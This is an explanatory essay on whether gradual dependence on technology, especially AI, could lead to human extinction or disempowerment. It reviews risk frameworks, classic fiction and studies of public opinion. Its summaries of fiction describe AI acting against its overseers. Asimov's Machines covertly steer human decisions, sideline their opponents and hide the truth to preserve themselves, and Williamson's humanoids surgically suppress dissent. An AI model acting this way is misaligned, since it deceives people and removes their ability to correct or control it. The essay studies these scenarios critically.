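# Could gradual dependence on technology lead to human extinction? The arguments, the evidence and the history of technological doomsday stories

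## Dependence, disempowerment, collapse and extinction

People depend on a technology when they cannot meet a need without it, because the alternative, the skill or the authority to do otherwise has gone. Most city dwellers depend in this way on electricity, piped water and long-distance food supply, and on the whole this has served them well. Writers have nonetheless worried about where such dependence might lead. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", an underground civilisation perishes when the machine that runs it breaks down. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control.

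This tradition mixes two fears. One is that machines will fail and the people who rely on them will die. The other is that machines will keep working while people gradually lose any say in what purposes the machines serve. Either could in principle lead to extinction, meaning the death of every living human, but they would do so in different ways, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

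### Three kinds of dependence

Infrastructure dependence, the most familiar kind, means that people cannot live, or cannot live where they do, without a working system. A family on the twentieth floor of a tower block has water only while electric pumps push it up. The family has not lost any skills or given up any decisions, but it has no other source of water. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the risk researcher Manheim compares older family farms with modern ones. An older farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, chips from particular factories and a connection to remote servers that process its data. If the servers go down, the irrigation may stop.

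Skill dependence sets in when people can no longer do a task themselves. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may be unable to cross a familiar city with a paper map. Whole trades lose skills in the same way. Farms once managed their supplies on paper, but Manheim observes that old techniques disappear when older workers leave and employers scrap the old equipment.

With authority dependence, people may still know how to do the task, but they no longer decide. For example, a bank's rules may require a loan officer to refuse an applicant because of a computed score, whatever the officer thinks. In a less visible form, an organisation's authority is mainly formal, because it has the legal right to switch a system off but no workable way to carry on without it.

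Different kinds of dependence need different remedies. A spare generator can restore the water supply but doesn't help people who can't read a map, and training a loan officer doesn't give them a say in lending decisions. One kind of dependence can also deepen another. If a company dismisses the last employees who can run a process by hand, its right to switch off the software becomes much less useful.

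### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, collapse and loss of control by what disappears in each. Public argument often treats them as degrees of the same disaster.

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction, even if the survivors were unable to have children. Whether their infertility would eventually lead to extinction depends on assumptions about biology and the technology still available.

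In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries could still be recoverable, and recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. To avoid this outcome, people must be able in practice to set objectives, challenge decisions and change how things are run, though they do not need to supervise every machine.

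The usual umbrella term is *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone would make a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is with dying out prematurely. And some futures with people still in them might be about as bad. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war that leaves survivors at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever re-emerging, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. The probability of existential catastrophe can therefore be much higher than the probability of extinction, because it also covers futures in which nobody dies early.

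Evidence for one of these outcomes is not automatically evidence for another. If a continent went without electricity for a year and a large part of its population died, that would show how lethal dependence on infrastructure can be, but not whether the survivors could rebuild. Even a permanent failure to rebuild would not show that they would die out, since people live in widely separated places and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees. Disempowerment is even more distinct from the other outcomes. Proof that officials and voters had lost control of an automated government would not directly show whether people would survive, and the population might be growing at the time. A disaster could also kill most of humanity and leave the rest fully in charge of their own affairs.

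Permanence is also hard to establish. Greaves imagines an observer writing shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover. However secure the regime looked, the observer could not be certain that it would last, and so could not know whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery will never happen. Anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

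### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a *pathway-and-barrier approach* to keep these claims apart. An analyst breaks the supposed route to an endpoint into steps, looks for separate evidence for each step, and asks what could stop the process there. Sienicki and Sienicki devised the approach for artificial intelligence (AI), but its logic applies to any technology. It does not estimate the probability of extinction, and they do not claim to have validated a complete chain of steps to any endpoint.

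What it does provide is a way of accounting for probabilities. Let C be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe, let E be the occurrence of at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three given that C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never properly recovers, and the second covers endpoints reached without one, including a slow loss of influence. An analyst who leaves out the second term assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that gradual disempowerment cannot happen. The equation is true by definition and does not show how large either term is.

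*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) distinguishes three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover from a global catastrophe. The probability of extinction from a given risk is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. If each were one in ten, p would be one in a thousand, and halving any one would halve p.

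According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the prevention layer works largely because people avoid processes that hurt them and expand processes that help them. A technology that people come to depend on usually does help them at every stage of its adoption, so this tendency increases dependence instead of preventing it. Any damage would lie in what people could no longer do later.

Barriers can also fail together. Two emergency systems that use the same communications network offer less protection than two independent ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on computers.

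### The failure chain

The first of the two routes to extinction can be called the failure chain, in which dependence leads to system failure, then mass death, failed recovery and extinction.

Manheim offers a simple model of how dependence raises the odds of failure. Suppose a system needs all of its N components, and each component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The whole system then fails with probability

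1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If a system fails whenever any one of its ten components fails, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has about a 9.6% chance of failing that year. With a hundred components, the chance is about 63%. Redundancy lowers the risk, and computer networks hold up well because engineers designed them to survive the loss of parts. Manheim worries that engineers plan backups for the faults they expect, and that firms pay for only as much resilience as benefits them, even though a failure would also hurt others.

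A system failure becomes a catastrophe only if it spreads and lasts. Manheim lists three preconditions for collapse. People must have no simpler alternative to fall back on. Failures must be rare enough for societies to build systems far more complex than they could maintain or replace in time. And failures must either trigger one another or share a common cause. In a small example of a shared cause, the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a pigment factory, and carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all depended on it.

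These preconditions support the strong hypothesis that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Manheim says it would be refuted if new technologies came to favour robustness in all the critical sectors, if resources became so plentiful that robustness was cheap, or if engineers learned to find hidden weaknesses before they caused trouble. Manheim also thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical. Even without such a change, emergency stocks, alternative suppliers, repair crews and manual procedures could each interrupt the chain between the first failure and mass death. Recovery would then depend on how much knowledge, equipment and coordination the survivors still had.

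The step from collapse to extinction is the hardest to justify. Manheim's preconditions are for collapse, and none of them explains why the survivors would die. The people who depend least on a system are the most likely to survive its failure, so the failure itself could kill everyone only if nearly everyone depended on the system. Today, some communities go months without outside contact, and some people have several years' worth of food stored.

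Extinction could also come more slowly, through what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a *capability risk*. Humanity permanently loses some important ability and, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years later, is wiped out by a hazard that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Dependence would contribute by weakening humanity's defences, not by causing extinction directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question how likely a collapse is to cause such a permanent loss.

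### The delegation chain

The delegation chain can end in extinction even if no technology fails. People hand decisions and work to machines, lose influence over them, find that the machines no longer serve them, and eventually die out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known current version of this argument and describes AI replacing people step by step in the economy, culture and government.

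The early steps are the easiest to interrupt. People have always delegated decisions to doctors and pilots as well as to machines, and this does no lasting harm as long as they can take the decisions back. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, that ability depends on fallback systems independent of the one in charge, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for changing over. Where these exist, a formal right to withdraw authority has some practical effect.

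Systems could go on feeding and housing people who had no power over them, so a loss of influence would not by itself lead to neglect. Something would have to make the systems stop, such as competition for the land and energy that people need to live, and people would have to be unable to force a change by then. For humans to go extinct, the systems would also have to deprive everyone, including people who could otherwise grow their own food. That would mean taking or ruining the land as well as withholding supplies, so secure possession of farmland and water could be a barrier to extinction.

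The two chains can join. Kasirzadeh contrasts a *decisive* hypothesis, in which an extremely capable AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. On the accumulative view, delegation could remove the barriers that would otherwise stop the failure chain, for example if the officials who once ran a power grid by hand had retired without successors. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in unrecoverable collapse, so anyone arguing that it leads to extinction would still have to explain what happens to the survivors.

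### What "realistic" can mean

People who call a pathway realistic may mean that it is logically possible, that it is mechanically plausible, or that it is probable enough to act on. A pathway is logically possible if it contains no contradiction, which is true even of a story in which every farmer forgets how to farm and every machine stops on the same afternoon. A pathway is mechanically plausible if each step has a known process behind it that could operate on the necessary scale and overcome the barriers, but its probability is still unknown.

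Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would act first on risks with a realistic chance of getting past all three layers of defence, but they set no numerical threshold. Whether a pathway is probable enough to act on depends partly on the stakes. Greaves notes that an existential catastrophe would be so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability could have very high expected value (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). On that reasoning, "realistic" might cover quite improbable events. But Greaves also notes that how bad premature extinction would be depends on disputed questions in ethics, including how much weight to give to people who would otherwise never exist. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every imaginable scenario deserves equal priority, since acting on one uses resources that could go to another.

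The word "risk" is similarly ambiguous. Kasirzadeh finds that people use it to mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequence. Two people may agree that dependence is an existential risk when one means only that it could contribute to a catastrophe and the other means that it probably will. The time period also matters, because a capability risk that is negligible before 2100 might not be over ten thousand years.

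Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Fiction can show that an outcome is logically possible and sometimes suggests a mechanism, but it cannot show how often that outcome would occur, because the writer chooses the ending. Experiments on readers and viewers can show whether stories make a danger seem more likely, but they do not measure the danger itself. The record of earlier warnings gives a rough idea of how often such alarms come true, though only surviving civilisations can look back on their record. Theory sets out the conditions under which one step would lead to the next. Researchers have measured the early steps directly, in studies of people who rely on automation and in real failures of power, water and communications, where they can count the deaths and time the recovery.

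The final links cannot be measured directly, but analysts can study what it would take to kill every survivor, and forecasters can put a number on their overall judgement. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared the methods behind 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. In the original version of the review (2019), they concluded that no single method is best. Seth Baum, who replied to them in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, explains the underlying difficulty: nobody can calculate the probability of the most severe catastrophes from past cases, because they have never happened.

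## Stories about dependence on machines since 1863

Novelists had worked out both the failure chain and the delegation chain long before anyone studied them as risks. Five works published between 1863 and 1950 contain most of the mechanisms in the modern theory of gradual disempowerment. In 2000, a magazine essay introduced many technologists to a sixth text, written by a murderer. Each author had to explain why people would go along with a process that ends badly for them, and those explanations can be checked against the real world even though the plots are invented.

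### Butler's evolving machines

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer. He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to engines and watches.

Machines don't breed, so in Butler's account human choice takes the place of natural selection. People keep the designs that serve them and improve them further. Butler compared the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ. It had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it shrank as smokers stopped resting their pipes that way. Butler argued that if people go on adding self-regulating power to machines, they will eventually find themselves the inferior race.

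Butler's machines never attack anyone. They need people to fuel, repair and build them, so he expects them to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs. He thinks humanity would survive and might even be better off. Butler nonetheless calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people must already be enslaved. That last inference is weak, because people also depend on farming too much to give it up overnight, yet farms do not control them.

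Butler recalled in a late preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country that destroyed its advanced machinery centuries earlier, and translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise adds an economic argument that the letter lacked. It argues that people who use machines wherever it is profitable do better than people who neglect them or use inferior ones. It also says that dependence grows too gradually to offend anybody's pride, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing more cheaply.

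It also argues that steam power allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would not return people to their earlier condition. The effect would be as if the population had doubled with no extra food. This mechanism is real, and it explains how people can come to need a technology for survival even though they once lived without it.

The treatise contains the closest thing in Butler to a claim about extinction. Its author writes that if people lost every machine, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. Only a few wretched individuals would remain, and within a year or two they would be worse off than monkeys. This prediction depends almost entirely on its extreme conditions. No power cut or war takes away knives and the knowledge of how to make them from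 everybody at once.

Unlike the people in the later stories, the Erewhonians stop the process. They destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years, a cut-off they choose after years of arguing over whether washerwomen may keep a certain kind of mangle. By the narrator's account, the civil war over the machines killed about half the population, which made it far deadlier than anything the machines had done by then. The treatise's author had admitted that he feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any machine then in existence.

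A rival Erewhonian writer answers that machines are extra limbs. A man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view, depending on machines is no more sinister than depending on legs. The writer's only serious worry is that an easier life will let human bodies degenerate until almost nothing is left but mind and mechanism.

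It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. The idea that people would breed their own successors entered literature partly as a joke about bad reasoning. Butler's narrator describes the Erewhonians as easily led, and in the preface to the second edition Butler called the machine chapters an example of the misuse of analogy.

### "The Machine Stops", step by step

E. M. Forster later named Butler's novel as an influence and described his own story, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early utopias. The story accordingly begins in a society whose machinery does everything it was meant to do.

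People live underground, each alone in an identical six-sided room. Buttons bring food, clothing, music and a hot bath, and a glowing plate shows the faces of friends on the other side of the world. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets any of them in person. Air-ships still fly on schedule, mostly empty, but she stays in her room because she likes it there.

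People lose their physical ability first. A passenger boarding an air-ship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual that everyone owns. He feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the book there, because at home the floor lifts dropped things back up. Some of this weakness is deliberate, since officials examine babies at birth and kill those who seem likely to grow up strong, on the theory that an athlete would be miserable in such a world.

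Technical knowledge is lost more subtly. The original designers left full directions, which their successors have mastered between them, but each knows only a portion. The better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours', and nobody understands the whole. Every part of the Machine may therefore have a competent attendant until the end, and testing the attendants one at a time might reveal nothing wrong.

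The Central Committee then abolishes the respirators that let people visit the surface, where the air is deadly to anyone raised underground. Few people object, because hardly anyone wanted to go. Around the same time, people begin to worship the Machine openly and pray to their copies of the Book. Forster doesn't blame the Committee for either change, since it is giving in to pressures that nobody can trace to a source. But once the Machine is holy, a warning about it sounds like blasphemy. When Vashti's rebellious son Kuno tells her that the Machine is stopping, she laughs, and the friend she repeats it to can't work out what it means.

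The first fault is a sighing noise in the recorded music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which does not accept personal complaints. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the tune. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way, but they protest when beds fail to appear all over the world, because they cannot get used to going without sleep. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A popular lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for it to recover, and the panic subsides.

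The central technical problem in the story is that the repair system is part of the machine it repairs. A fault that reaches the repair system cannot be fixed from inside, and nobody is left outside to fix it. When the authorities finally think of training people to run the central power station, which is in France, they ask the inhabitants of Sumatra.

Finally, the communication system fails everywhere without warning, and the silence alone kills thousands of people who have never lived without the Machine's hum. Others fight in the dark tunnels, fall on live rails or suffocate as the air supply runs down. Vashti's door still opens because it has a simple hinge that is not connected to the power station. An air-ship then crashes through the city, and she and Kuno die together.

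Humanity outlives them. Years earlier, Kuno had climbed an old ventilation shaft to the surface, which everyone believed to be lifeless, and had seen a woman come to help him before one of the Mending Apparatus's worm-like tentacles killed her. As he dies, he tells Vashti that he has seen and spoken to people who are hiding in the mist and ferns until the underground civilisation stops. Kuno is the only witness to these survivors, and his mother had thought him mad, but they are the story's source of hope at the end. When Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again, Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson.

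Forster's story ends with the collapse of a civilisation and the death of nearly everyone who depended on it, while people who never depended on it survive. The story also meets Manheim's three preconditions for collapse. The ban on respirators removes the simpler alternative, years of reliable service let general understanding of the machine lapse, and reliance on a single power station gives every failure a common cause. Forster had to build each of these conditions into the plot. If Sumatra had had its own power station and engineers, the same neglect in France would have caused only a regional disaster.

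### Protection and benign rule

The people in Forster's story die because their machine breaks down. After the Second World War, two American science fiction writers asked what would happen if the machines worked perfectly.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) follows Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids. A competitor arrives from another planet offering humanoids, sleek black robots run by one central brain. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm."

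The humanoids begin their takeover through business. They offer every home a free trial and ask householders to sign over their property in return, calling this a legal formality. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his own humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans after seeing how much money the humanoids have deposited. The firm that delivers his last consignment of androids has already signed itself over to them. When Underhill, distressed, drives through a red light, the officer who stops him is a humanoid temporarily helping the police. It tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

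Most of these steps are voluntary, and several are attractive. Underhill can see that the advertising booklet is irresistible. But every customer who accepts makes it harder for the rest to refuse, because the employers, lenders and suppliers they rely on disappear. Underhill loses his business within days, though he never agrees to anything.

The humanoids count nearly everything worth doing as harmful. Kirkus Reviews wrote of *The Humanoids*, the novel Williamson later built on the story, that the directive ends up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. Unhappiness counts as harm too, and *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the review site Troynovant, points out that the humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, removing both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. They do this to Sledge, the old inventor who created them and has tried to destroy their central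 brain. Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, assures them that he is perfectly happy, though he has nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

Troynovant also notes that Williamson's directive contains much the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or allow harm through inaction, then require it to obey orders and protect itself. Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", which reaches a far more comfortable conclusion from similar rules.

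Four great computers, called the Machines, each plan the economy of one region of the world. Stephen Byerley, the world's elected Co-ordinator, notices small errors that should not occur. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late and a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should. He visits the officials who run the regions and finds them calm. The official for the Tropics calls his Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without if they had to. His colleague in the North calls it only a tool, and points out that it still cannot judge raw cotton as well as an experienced buyer.

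Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who oppose the Machines, and he wants to outlaw it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines arranged the errors themselves. When an executive ignores a Machine's advice, the Machine takes this into account and can bias its next answer so that the same disobedience leads to the result it intended. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole and concluded that their own destruction would be the greatest harm. To prevent it, they make each error just large enough that one of their opponents loses an important job.

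This mechanism is subtler than Williamson's because hardly anyone knows that the Machines are now in control. An official who believes people can do without the Machines could test that only by trying, and the Machines would have anticipated the attempt. Calvin admits that her account is a guess. The Machines will not confirm it, and she thinks this is because the truth would hurt people's pride.

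Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. She has a point, but people often learned to resist those forces over the centuries, whereas the Machines learn from resistance, identify the people behind it and have them moved to other posts. The two characters really disagree about whether that matters if everyone is peaceful and well fed, and Asimov leaves the question open. The story also depends on the Machines aiming at humanity's good, which they do because their engineers built in the First Law. Calvin supposes that the Machines might decide on a simpler civilisation with fewer people, and would steer towards it without telling anyone.

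### The passage that Bill Joy quoted

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Near the beginning Joy quoted a long passage about intelligent machines from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy did not learn until he turned the page of Kurzweil's book that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

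The author was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people, Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray, and injured 23 others. The passage comes from the manifesto that he forced into print in 1995 by threatening to kill again. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

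Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can, and considers what happens if people let the machines make all the decisions. He suggests that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had no practical choice but to accept their decisions, without anyone deliberately surrendering power or the machines seizing it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better. In time the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

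If people keep control, Kaczynski expects a small elite to hold it, because only an elite would command the large systems. The elite would no longer need anyone else's labour. It might exterminate the majority, reduce the birth rate until the majority died out, or look after everyone kindly and keep them occupied with hobbies. In that last case people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals, a comparison Butler had made in 1863.

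Joy called Kaczynski's bombings murderous and criminally insane. One of them had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy quoted the passage because he reluctantly saw some merit in its reasoning and felt he had to confront it. Kaczynski's crimes and notoriety have no bearing on whether the argument is sound, but the passage contains no evidence for any of its steps.

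Joy asked another friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, about Kurzweil's idea that people would gradually merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Forster's characters come to accept foul bath water in the same way. Joy worried less about gradual dependence than about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves out of control. He proposed *relinquishment*, a decision not to pursue certain kinds of dangerous knowledge.

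Most of the published replies disputed that proposal. Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), agreed that the dangers were real but argued that giving up whole fields of research would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. He favoured narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the open environment. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), objected that relinquishment would fail because the least scrupulous developers would carry on, and that it would sacrifice great benefits. Neither objection shows that people won't drift into dependence. If anything, the claim that nobody can halt a useful technology supports Kaczynski's premise.

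In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, argued that Joy had projected how technology would advance without considering how society would change. In the 1950s, forecasters had promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had foreseen an atomic apocalypse, but neither happened. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements redirect technologies as they develop, as public opposition to genetically modified food was doing when Brown and Duguid wrote.

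This reply challenges the assumption in every drift story that nobody will intervene. It works best for technologies that people dislike. Shoppers could easily refuse genetically modified crops because they saw little to gain from them. Kaczynski's argument concerns machines that people welcome because they give better results. When each step is an improvement, protest may come late or not at all. But societies have also regulated products that people enjoyed, such as cigarettes, so popularity does not always prevent regulation.

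### The plots compared

| Work | What people hand over | Why nobody stops it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, letter (1863) | Their labour and, in time, their supremacy | Machines are useful, and giving them up seems impossible | People live on as well-treated domestic animals |
| Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | Work on which a larger population comes to depend | Users of machines outdo everyone else, and the change is gradual; the Erewhonians do stop it | Civil war and the destruction of advanced machines |
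| Forster (1909) | Every bodily need, and the work of repair | People revere the Machine, adapt to its faults and understand only their own part of it | Collapse, with survivors on the surface |
| Williamson (1947) | Work, property and the right to take risks | Free service ruins the alternatives, and surgery ends dissent | Safe and permanent captivity |
| Asimov (1950) | Economic planning | The Machines allow for disobedience and sideline their opponents | Peace and plenty under hidden rule |
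| Kaczynski's passage (1995) | Decisions too complex for people to make | Machines decide better, and switching them off would be suicide | Machine control, or rule by an elite that may eliminate everyone else |

None of the six ends with the death of every human. Even in Kaczynski's worst case, the elite survives. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", comes closer. Once robots do all the work, people stop having children, and the robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder. Humanity's near-extinction in the play results from infertility and a massacre as well as dependence.

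Writers have their own reasons for leaving people alive, so the scarcity of extinctions in these stories is not reassuring evidence. Somebody has to survive to learn the lesson, and readers of "The Machine Stops" can hope to be among the survivors Kuno describes. The recurring mechanisms are not independent confirmation either, because Butler reused his own letter, Forster had read Butler, and Williamson and Asimov wrote for the same magazine under the same editor.

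These works suggest possible mechanisms, some of them precise enough to investigate. An engineer can find out whether the crews who restore a telephone network need that network to do their job, which is the problem Forster described with the Mending Apparatus. An economist can study whether firms that decline to automate go out of business, as "The Book of the Machines" implies they would.

A well-made plot can mislead readers about probability, because the details that make it convincing also make it less likely. If a story needs six developments, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of one in 64, or about 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is about 53%. A novelist can make either version equally gripping, and readers cannot tell from the text which is closer to the truth.

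## Whether stories change what people believe and what governments do

People who read and watch many stories about dangerous machines might come to overestimate the danger. The most reliable way to test this is to choose at random who sees a story and who doesn't. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference in their opinions must come from the story or from chance. Few researchers have done this with fiction. More often they have tested news articles, headlines or single phrases, or compared people who already watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't.

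### "Killer robots" and science fiction fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with images from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a 2018 study, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, using the phrase "killer robots" with some of them. They also asked which hit films and series from a list each person had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons.

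Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that people supported a campaign against the weapons equally whether or not its name included "killer robots". When Young and Carpenter invited people to explain their views, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

The most committed fans, who had seen a lot of science fiction, were the exception. They were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if the film questions came first. Because the researchers set the order of the questions, the second result is some evidence that thinking about films can affect a fan's answer. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and patterns in subgroups are often due to chance.

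The first result doesn't show that films caused the opposition, because people chose whether to watch them. People who already worry about military technology may seek out films about it. Something else may also lead people to both watch the films and oppose the weapons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reported that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. If those groups also watch more science fiction, fans would oppose the weapons more than other people do even if the films had no effect.

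Other surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to view robots and AI more favourably. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes towards robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative they were (r = −0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes). In a March 2020 survey of 1,900 US adults, overseen by University of Delaware researchers, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch the genre.

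These results are the opposite of what one would expect if frightening films simply made viewers afraid of machines. Fans may like AI in general and still object to weapons that kill on their own. But Riek and colleagues also point out that people who enjoy science fiction were probably already interested in technology. They recruited 132 of their respondents at a London event where guests in costume explored sets from *Blade Runner* before watching it, so many of the respondents were hardly typical film-goers.

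### Doomsday in the news

Several larger experiments have tested whether people respond to factual warnings about an AI catastrophe, which lack the characters and plot that might make fiction more persuasive.

Critics often say that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same complaint about popular stories of superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this criticism in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, depending on their group. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style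 of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

The five doomsday headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. When participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

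Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that doomsday headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, those who had seen them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. This is good evidence about ordinary people's opinions but weaker evidence about parliamentary committees, because a committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between risks, while survey respondents can rate every risk highly.

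The analysis in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included 97 Americans who answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

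The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37. But everyone answered different questions about testing before and afterwards, which may account for some of the difference. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the fear of gradual dependence.

In the main part of the experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, much as the phrase "killer robots" had made none to the opinions of Young and Carpenter's respondents. A text's claims seem to affect readers more than the words it uses for the machine.

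People may believe a message and still not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes. In each question, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked that theme fourth.

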